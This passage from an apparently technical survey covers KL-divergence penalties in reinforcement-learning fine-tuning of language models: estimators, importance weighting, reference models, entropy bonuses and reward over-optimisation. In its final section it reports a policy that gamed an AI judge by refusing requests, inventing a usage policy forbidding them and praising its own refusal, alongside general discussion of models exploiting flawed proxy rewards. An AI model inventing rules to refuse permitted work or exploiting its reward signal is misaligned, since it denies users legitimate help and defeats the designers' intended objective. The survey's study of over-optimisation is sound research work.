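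*EMA Policy Gradient* argues that token-level penalties are nevertheless better for reasoning and tool use, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. In its tests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to answer questions with a search engine. The model averaged 10.6% over seven datasets with WARP, an earlier method that penalises whole responses, and 31.2% with GRPO and a token-level penalty. WARP and GRPO are different algorithms, so the KL penalty may not account for the whole gap.

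The same paper reduces the noise at each token by calculating the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and estimating the rest from one extra sample. This takes far less memory than the full sum. With 32 tokens calculated exactly and a slowly updated reference, the average score rose from 34.8% to 36.4% with the reverse KL and to 42.3% with the forward KL. Adding a term that moves probability towards less likely tokens raised the reverse KL score to 42.5%.

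Applying k3 to the probability of a whole response is risky because ρ can be very large. If the log-ratio for the response is 20, k2 is 200 but k3 is about 485 million. Diffusion language models face this problem because they refine many tokens together and have no simple token-by-token probabilities. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the three estimates on Sudoku puzzles and found that training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward.

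### Experiments with fresh samples

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 problems from MATH. They compared k3 in the loss with the correct gradient by plotting reward against divergence from the reference. The two curves were similar at β = 0.001 and at other temperatures. Using k1 in the loss produced the most divergence for a given reward, as expected of a method with no effective penalty.

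The results were probably similar because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the forward and reverse KL have nearly equal gradients. For example, if the policy gives two options equal probability and the reference gives them 0.49 and 0.51, both gradients are 0.010. The researchers then distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one, which starts much further from its target. Using k3 in the loss reduced the reverse KL only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with the two noise reductions.

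In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the placements more broadly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the reference was the starting model.

| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
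| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every temperature except 0.1. The Qwen model trained normally at 0.05 but not at 1. Putting k1 in the loss has no effect on average, so the instability probably comes from its noise, which grows with β.

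Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, subjects that training had not covered. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science with k1 in the reward, while the Llama model scored 16% and 4% higher. Because only Qwen gained more on science than on mathematics, the results do not show that a correct gradient mainly helps outside the training domain.

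Part of the advantage may come from the strength of the penalty. The same β restrains the policy by different amounts under the two placements, and lower values of β gave better scores for both. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and found little difference in a similar task. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and forward KL during training, but neither measure explained the gap.

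A further test supports the theory more directly. At β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues put k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Both versions outperformed k3 in the loss alone, as did k1 in the reward alone. The best results came from k1 in the reward alone on mathematics and k3 in both places on science.

### Samples from an older policy

These calculations assume that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, training often uses one large batch for several updates, so every update after the first uses samples from an earlier policy. Zhang points out that a mismatch can exist even before the first update. The software that generates text quickly may round numbers or process probabilities differently from the training software, so the same model gives slightly different probabilities in each.

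Suppose the older policy gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current policy gives them 0.5 each. The average of k1 over the old samples is 0.473, although the current divergence is 0.144. The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight

w = π(y) / π_old(y)

which is 0.625 for the first token and 2.5 for the second. The weighted average is 0.144 again. Gradients need the same correction. Without it, k2 in the loss gives 0.318 instead of 0.275.

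Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO applies importance weights to the reward part of its objective but not to the KL penalty. Their correction replaces k3 with w × k3. When the program differentiates w as well, the gradient for each sample is

w × log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π

which averages to the reverse-KL gradient of that token's choice. The weight therefore corrects for the outdated sample and also supplies the part of the gradient that k3 in the loss omits. It helps even on fresh samples, where w is 1 but its derivative is not zero.

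*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, uses this correction and describes the instability it prevents. Suppose a sampled token has probability 0.5 under the reference but only 0.001 under the policy. With plain k3 in the loss, the gradient is about −499 ∇log π, which pushes very strongly to make the token more likely. With the correction, the coefficient on ∇log π is −6.2 times the importance weight.

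In tests on Qwen3-4B with a context of 8,000 tokens, the best score on the 2025 AIME was 52.1%, from a version of Zhang and colleagues' method that uses the reverse KL. GRPO reached 40.6%, and DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty, reached 47.4%. These results do not isolate the effect of the corrected penalty, because the new method also limits large weights differently and uses a recent copy of the policy as the reference.

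Weighting each token separately also leaves an error, because it corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. A full correction needs the product of the weights for all the tokens so far, which quickly becomes extreme. If the weight is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000. Programs usually clip large weights, which reduces the variance but biases the gradient again.

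### Training without importance weights

The KL penalty offers another way to use old samples. For the optimal policy π*, DPO's formula for the reward rearranges to

r(y) − β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] = β log Z

for every response. In the running example at β = 0.1, the left side is 0.770 for all three answers. If a program subtracts the average of this quantity over the sampled responses, nothing remains to change the policy, whichever policy produced the samples. The optimal policy therefore stays where it is without any weights. When β is zero this fails, because wrong answers still score below the average and continue to push the policy.

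Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study updates that multiply each response's reward, minus a baseline, by some weight. They prove that, in text generation, the optimal policy is a fixed point only if the update uses either importance weights for whole responses or a KL penalty with a baseline that equals β log Z at the optimum. The average over a group of responses is such a baseline. Having the optimal policy as a fixed point is a weak requirement, because training might never reach it. Their performance guarantee also requires data that cover the responses of every policy the model could learn.

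The squared difference between the left side of the same identity and a constant is a loss that can be minimised on old or new samples. If all rewards are equal and the constant matches them, this loss is proportional to k2. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) uses this connection to derive a single loss for both kinds of data.

Zhang's method, KLPO, fits a similar equation with the policy that generated each sample as the reference, so that policy's probability appears inside a logarithm. If a response is 1,000 times as likely under the current policy as under the one that generated it, the importance weight is 1,000 but the log-ratio is only 6.9, so there is less need for clipping.

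### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, generation does not wait for updates, so nearly all samples are outdated. Shah and colleagues tested the KL penalty in this setting with β = 0.005 and three levels of delay between generation and training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. None of the four placements has an exact gradient on old samples, so the results show only that the two stable ones are robust in practice. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same pattern on MATH, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test.

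Longer training can be unstable even when the gradient is correct. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that continued training of a reasoning model eventually collapsed with β up to 0.1, while with β = 1 it was stable but stopped improving. The results were the same with k3 and with k2, whose gradient is correct at each token for fresh samples.

### What libraries and developers use

Training libraries let the user choose where to apply the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select k1 in the reward for three widely used libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. A fourth, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss. Tang and Munos identified TRL and Open Instruct as projects whose code differentiated the KL estimate directly. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documents a k3 function and warns that it is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy being scored.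 Two programs with a "KL penalty" and the same β may therefore optimise different objectives.

Developers also differ in whether and how they apply the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines the corrected k3 with a filter for outdated samples, which ignores a response with a below-average reward if the current policy has become much less likely to write it. The developers varied the strength of the penalty by subject and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, describes training without a KL penalty because the policy and a separate reference model did not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used.

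## What changes when the reference is changed or removed?

Removing the reference model saves memory, but removing or replacing it changes the optimal policy. For a given reference, the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of that reference by the reward, so we can compare references by tilting each one with the same rewards.

The table shows the effect of changing or removing the reference in the running example at β = 0.5. We assume that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, has raised the probability of the correct answer B from 0.09 to 0.30 and that of the correct answer C from 0.01 to 0.10. The two moving references both start from the pretrained model. In each round, we train the policy to its optimum and then update the reference.

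| Reference | A (wrong) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 |
| Running average, five rounds | 0.354 | 0.582 | 0.065 |
| Previous policy, five rounds | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

RLHF normally uses the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, because reinforcement learning starts from that model. The wrong answer is much less likely with this reference than with the pretrained one, because training on demonstrations has already lowered its probability. Over all the texts that a language model could write, a uniform reference would put most of its probability on nonsense. It looks attractive here only because the example has just three answers.

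### Refitting to the previous policy

Suppose a developer trains a policy to its optimum, makes it the new reference, and trains again with the same rewards and β. The first round turns the original model π₀ into π₀ exp(r/β), apart from the normalising constant. The second round multiplies this by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the optimal policy for the original reference at temperature β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same result as one round at β = 0.1. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this scheme with a fixed β and notes that responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions.

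The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. In the example, the five policies diverge from their immediate predecessors by 0.41, 0.36, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.002 nats. These figures add up to 0.87, but the last policy diverges from the original model by 2.30 nats, which is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. With more rounds, the policy approaches the original model conditioned on the highest reward, whatever the value of β.

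A second penalty, on divergence from the original model, restores the limit. If the penalty on divergence from the previous policy has weight β₁ and the penalty on divergence from the original has weight β₂, the policy converges over successive rounds to π₀ exp(r/β₂), normalised. β₁ affects only how many rounds this takes.

A running average moves the reference more gradually. After each update,

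new reference = η × old reference + (1 − η) × current policy

where η is slightly below 1. Programs average the models' parameters, but the effect is easier to calculate for log-probabilities. If the policy reaches its optimum before each update, the update multiplies the reference by exp((1 − η)r/β), apart from normalisation. With η = 0.9, the value in the table, ten updates move the reference as far as one full reset.

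In practice the policy and the average move together, a case that *EMA Policy Gradient* analyses. Consider one direction in the space of parameters, and let g be the gradient of the reward, α the learning rate and c the curvature of the KL divergence. If g and c change slowly, the gap between the policy and the average settles at

αg / (1 − η + αβc)

The policy then moves at a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβc) of its speed without a penalty. For η = 0.99 and αβc = 0.01, the fraction is one half. An averaged reference therefore slows the policy but doesn't stop it. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the fraction is zero, so the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. The gap becomes unstable if αβc exceeds 1 + η, so a strong penalty combined with a high learning rate can disrupt training.

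### Averaged and reset references in language models

*EMA Policy Gradient* tested the average by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 mathematics problems. Mean accuracy over six test sets was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO with a fixed reference and 52.8% with the average. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts also improved. In the search-engine task, the average raised accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. With the more exact KL estimate, the best setting was η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps, so the reference mainly reflected about the last thousand steps. The average needs no additional memory because it replaces the fixed copy.

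There is also a theoretical argument for resets. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to get a best response. It constructs a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples, yet REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, takes exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. This happens even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response.

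Responses that are good but not the best cause the trouble. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30. The gradient raises the expected reward mainly by moving probability from the third response to the second, and the probability of the best response falls. As that response becomes rarer, it affects the gradient less, so its probability can take a very long time to recover.

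A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. The policy can come within ε of the maximum reward only if β is of order ε. Huang and colleagues show that such a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

Resets let the developer use a much larger β, since each round only has to improve on the last. When a round reaches its optimum, the best response cannot lose probability, because the tilt multiplies its probability by exp(r_max/β)/Z. Here r_max is the highest reward, and Z is at most exp(r_max/β). In the three-response example, one exact round at β = 1 raises the best response's probability from 0.05 to 0.067.

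Huang and colleagues prove that approximate rounds also preserve coverage for policies that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features. In a simulation with a reset every 100 steps, reward rose faster than under REINFORCE, and the best response kept becoming more common. However, they designed the simulated problem to be difficult, and the guarantee does not cover training all of a language model's parameters. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect resets to help, but does not estimate how much they help in practice.

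Which model the reference is reset to also matters. *ARMOR* trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until just before its accuracy on held-out problems began to fall, then continued from that checkpoint. The runs with a KL penalty used this checkpoint as the reference. When the reference was the original base model instead, performance quickly got worse. A penalty towards a much weaker model can pull the policy back towards mistakes it has already corrected.

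### Iterated references in offline learning

An offline learner cannot try out a new reference, so a bad update is harder to detect. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first measured how much the quality of the reference matters. From each of four datasets for simulated robots, they took the best, middle and worst 5% of trajectories and trained one policy to imitate each group. They then used each of these policies as the reference for the same algorithm. Better references led to better results, and the resulting policy always matched or beat its reference.

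Hu and colleagues then looked for a way to improve the reference without better data. Their method starts with the behaviour policy as the reference, then uses each round's policy as the reference for the next, recalculating the action values each time. An action with zero probability under the behaviour policy stays at zero in every round, so exact updates never use an action missing from the data. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the method converges to the best policy that uses only actions found in the data. Their bound on the remaining gap halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

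In a test on a grid of 49 squares, the goal was in the upper right, but the behaviour policy moved down or left 80% of the time. The iterated method found an optimal route at every temperature tested, while keeping the behaviour policy as a fixed reference gave worse results at high temperatures.

The same procedure performed poorly with neural networks. A few gradient steps do not reach the exact optimum, so the policy can drift towards actions outside the data. The drifted policy then becomes the reference for the next round, and the errors accumulate. Hu and colleagues solved this by adding a penalty for distance from the behaviour policy, which restores a limit on how far the policy can move in total.

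The resulting algorithm is TD3+BC, a simple and widely used offline method, with an added penalty for moving away from the previous policy. On D4RL, the addition raised the average score from 67.5 to 79.5 over 15 locomotion datasets and from 27.3 to 69.3 over six ant mazes. Training took 8.5 seconds per epoch instead of 7.4. Some other methods still scored higher, including EDAC on locomotion (82.9) and Diffusion-QL in the mazes (75.4). The balance between the two penalties needed tuning, because too much weight on the behaviour policy limited final performance and too little let the policy drift.

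### A reference that sees the policy's own answers

Some moving references depend on what the policy has just written. In one form of self-distillation, the teacher is a running average of the student, and its prompt includes a correct answer that the student gave to the same question. The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that self-distillation can change the odds between equally correct answers, which an ordinary KL penalty preserves. Suppose B and C are two such answers, and B supplies 90% of the correct demonstrations and C the other 10%. If a demonstration of B triples the teacher's odds of B over C, and a demonstration of C cuts them to a third, the log-odds rise by 0.8 × log 3 on average. The optimal odds then increase from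 9:1 to about 22:1. Adding a KL penalty towards the original model with β = 1 reduces them only to about 14:1. As B becomes more common, it also supplies more of the demonstrations.

In a simulation with two equally good groups of actions, this process settled on one group at every value of β tested, while GRPO with any positive β kept both. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find paths through graphs. Self-distillation did well on single attempts, but further attempts rarely solved problems that earlier ones had missed. Self-distillation failed completely on a test that required less common routes.

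### Deriving SimPO from a uniform reference

With a uniform reference, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, use this to explain Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a method that learns from comparisons as DPO does but without a reference model. The maximum-entropy optimum is exp(r/β)/Z, and solving for the reward gives

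r(x, y) = β log π*(y | x) + β log Z(x)

This is DPO's formula without π_ref, and Z again cancels when two responses are compared:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log π*(y₁ | x) − β log π*(y₂ | x))

Replacing π* with the policy being trained and minimising −log P gives the core of SimPO. The loss that practitioners use has two further parts:

−log σ((β/|y₁|) log π(y₁ | x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂ | x) − γ)

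Here y₁ is the preferred response, |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün stress that the division by length and the margin, both practical additions, do not follow from maximum entropy.

Dividing by length compensates for the missing reference. In DPO, subtracting the reference's log-probabilities removes most of the effect of length. Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and the other has 10 tokens with an average of −1.2. Their total log-probabilities are −20 and −12, so the core formula initially favours the shorter response by 8β. Dividing by length instead favours the preferred response by 0.2β. But it also makes the temperature, β/|y|, depend on the response's length. Unless all responses are equally long, the policy that best fits the preferences is no longer the maximum-entropy policy.

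The margin replaces another effect of the reference. DPO compares the policy's log-odds between the two responses with the reference's, so the reference sets a different threshold for each pair. Çağatan and Akgün found that the average of these thresholds stayed within a narrow range during DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter model. This may be why a constant margin works in their place.

### Why sequence entropy favours long responses

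In online training with an entropy bonus, the reward for a response becomes r(x, y) − β log π(y | x). If the policy has an average entropy of 1 nat per token, each extra token adds about β to the expected reward, with no log-reference term to offset it.

The exact optimum is even more extreme. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000 times as many 53-token responses as 52-token ones, so a uniform distribution over responses puts nearly all its probability on the longest. If sensible summaries vary by about 2 nats per token, there are about e⁵⁰⁴ times as many nonsense responses as sensible ones at 53 tokens. At β = 0.05, the reward model would have to score nonsense 25 points lower to make sensible summaries as likely as nonsense overall, and reward scores in such experiments typically have a standard deviation of about 1.

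Çağatan and Akgün therefore divided the entropy term by response length. This lowers the required difference in reward to about 0.5, and a response no longer earns a larger bonus just for being longer.

### Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus online

The researchers tested this reward on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with Pythia models of three sizes. They trained each model from a supervised fine-tuned version for about one pass through the data. They compared entropy weights from 0.01 to 0.5 with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, and GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against the dataset's own. In the table, "over-optimised" means that training optimised the reward model's score at the expense of the summaries' quality.

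| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Over-optimised | Over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Stable |
| 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

The stable 1B runs improved on the starting model, but a run with no entropy bonus did about as well, so the improvement came from the low learning rate rather than the bonus. Entropy fell during the stable runs and rose during the over-optimised ones, the opposite of what one would expect if higher entropy protected against over-optimisation.

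Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term responds when the policy drifts away from ordinary text. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus gives extra reward to any response to which the policy assigns low probability, including a bad one, and does not steer the policy towards good text. In the entropy runs, the divergence between successive policies kept increasing. For the 2.8B model, this continued even when they reduced PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001.

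Reversing the sign of the entropy term made it reward predictable responses. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this prevented over-optimisation in the 1B model and gave results competitive with the KL penalty, but no setting gave a stable improvement in the 2.8B model. The 1B result suggests that the entropy bonus contributed to the failure, but the 2.8B result shows that removing or reversing the bonus is not a general remedy.

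Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worse than the other two. The comparison also changes more than the reference, because only the entropy term was divided by length. For a 50-token summary, this division makes the term 50 times weaker than the entropy term inside a KL penalty with the same β. Many of the entropy runs therefore had almost no regularisation.

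SimPO avoids some of these problems because it trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy cannot generate a strange response and receive a high score for it. However, every SimPO run on the 1B model over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

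Many reasoning models are trained with β = 0, which removes the penalty for diverging from the reference. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, describe this setting as common for verifiable tasks. One reason to drop the penalty is that an automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Another is that the penalty discourages solutions that the starting model rarely produces, which may be the ones that training needs to find. Several large training programmes still keep a penalty.

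A KL penalty summed over the response tends to grow with the response's length. If the policy diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over a 10,000-token response is 100 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 5, which would outweigh a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, it would be 0.1.

Mittal and colleagues trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems without a penalty, using only samples from the current policy, for 500 or 1,000 steps. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. In one version, the reward was for correct answers. In the other two, it was the log-probability of the response under the starting model, with no entropy bonus.

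| Reward | Best checkpoint (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Log-probability under the starting model | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| The same, ignoring the end-of-text token | 63.1 | 60.0 |

Training on correctness was stable without any penalty. Training on the log-reference term alone collapsed, because short responses have higher probability and the policy learned to stop early. Leaving the end-of-text token out of the calculation mostly prevented this.

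The researchers also combined the correctness reward with a KL penalty whose reference was the starting model's distribution raised to a power. Lower values of β gave higher and more stable accuracy. However, a power above 1 increases the ratios between the reference's probabilities (a power of 2 would change B's advantage over C from 9:1 to 81:1), so some of these runs did not test an ordinary KL penalty.

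In other experiments, training needed a KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports that a small positive β was necessary to prevent collapse when training updated all of a model's parameters. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch using GRPO and a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, for moving away from the policy that had generated the current batch. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of each attempt. In *ARMOR*, the model trained without a penalty became less accurate on new problems while its training reward continued to rise.

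Differences in the amount of training and the age of the samples may explain much of the disagreement. Mittal and colleagues used fresh samples and relatively short runs. *Target Policy Optimization* reused each batch for several updates, and *ARMOR* deliberately continued training past the point of best performance. Shah and colleagues also found that asynchronous training on older samples was unstable without a penalty. A verifiable reward makes the penalty less necessary, but reusing old samples or training for a long time can make it useful again.

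Leading open-weight developers also vary in how they handle the reference. According to *ARMOR*, DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001 and updated its reference periodically. Huang and colleagues show that the method behind the Kimi models resets its reference implicitly, by fitting the log-ratios between successive policies to the rewards. Among models from 2026, *Aryabhata 2* used no KL penalty. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with GRPO, then combined them through on-policy distillation, with the specialists as teachers.

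### What else limits drift

Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that a policy trained without a penalty usually stays fairly close to its starting point, because training begins there and rarely runs to convergence. Sampling from the current policy also helps keep it close, since the policy cannot learn from a response it never generates. These effects limit how far training moves the policy in practice, but they do not change the optimum.

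Clipping with a range of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% per batch. But the next batch starts from the new probability, so 38 such increases can make a rare token 1,000 times as likely. Clipping therefore restrains each step but not the total change, as would a reference that resets after every batch. It also has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, because the policy has not yet moved when the program computes that update.

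A small learning rate delays drift. The 1B and 6.9B Pythia models over-optimised at one learning rate but trained stably at a tenth of it. Even at the lower rate, divergence from the starting model grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so longer training might still have led to over-optimisation.

Early stopping limits how far the model moves in total, but the developer has to know when to stop. The training reward may keep rising after performance on new problems has begun to fall. A better guide is performance on a separate set of problems, provided that they resemble the tasks the model will face.

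*ARMOR* removes the penalty but keeps the reference as a source of training data. Each group of sampled responses includes one correct response from the reference, to help the policy retain solutions it might otherwise lose. The method also replaces the policy's probability in the clipped ratio with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference's. If a token has probability 0.01 under the old policy and 0.20 under the reference, ordinary clipping at 0.2 allows an increase to 0.012. With a weight of 0.8 on the policy, the limit becomes 0.022. The policy can therefore return to tokens the reference favours faster than it can move towards tokens that are unlikely under both. In the mathematics tests, its accuracy continued to improve where that of the unpenalised run had declined.

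## Does the penalty stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its reference, but within that limit the policy still favours the responses that earn the most reward, including those the reward scores too highly by mistake. Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy reward, as distinct from what the designers want. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the intended quality falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether the penalty prevents over-optimisation depends on how large the reward's errors are, which responses they affect and how common those responses are under the reference.

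### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, either with PPO or by choosing the best of n samples, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

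The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best of n: gain = d(a − b d)

PPO: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For PPO, a was about the same for every size of proxy, while b was smaller for larger proxies, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and at a larger divergence. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence reaches 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

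The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, then wrongly apply the same rule to very long ones. Random noise alone is not enough. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold score, so the gold score never falls.

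Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on β. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. This fits the theory, because the exponential tilt gives the highest proxy reward for a given divergence, with no guarantee about the intended reward. The researchers warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

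### Tests on newer models

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores from 0 to 9, then used these smaller judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned close to the maximum from them, while their gold scores collapsed. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse, though larger judges delayed it. The researchers put the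 penalty in GRPO's loss, where the usual estimate has the gradient of the forward KL, so they probably did not test the exact reverse-KL penalty.

A policy's gold score can rise because the policy is exploiting the judge. Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring, and the policies' gold scores rose throughout training. But the responses showed that a Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high scores. GPT-4.1 also favoured them on a public benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. These runs had no KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would have prevented the strategy.

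### How much divergence the data can support

A developer who sets a limit on divergence needs to know how far the reward model can be trusted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this limit to the number of human comparisons. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

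σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, gives the square-root growth already familiar from normally distributed rewards. The second arises because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average.

Once K exceeds the second limit, more divergence cannot increase the attainable true reward. This limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. With p = 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, which increases the largest possible gain by only 37%. Doubling a large dataset raises the limit by about 0.69 nats.

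The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Across model sizes and label noise levels, the square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A formula using log M without the square root did almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from the reference and did not train policies. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a developer could not use 13.3 nats directly as the limit for a PPO run.

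### Rare outputs with very large errors

KL divergence is an average, so a small value can hide a large change in a rare output. Suppose the reference produces some output once in a million responses, and the policy raises this to 1% while scaling down everything else in proportion. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082

If the reward model mistakenly gives this output a score of 1,000 and everything else about 0, the average proxy reward rises by 10. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.008.

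Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen at any scale if the rewards are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. They choose a threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c and produces a KL divergence of about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. The table shows this divergence for c = 10.

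| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if P = 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | KL cost if P = exp(−t) (light-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the required divergence approaches zero as t increases, so for any average reward and any positive limit on divergence, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. The partition function Z is then infinite at every temperature, and no optimal policy exists.

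If the true value of responses is light-tailed, policies with such small divergences cannot increase that value much. Almost all of their extra reward is therefore error, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The result applies to text generation when the reward depends only on the finished text, and it does not require the error to be independent of the true value. The result proves that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on how the model is trained.

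The outlook is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the proxy is the true value V plus an error X, the tilt separates into two factors:

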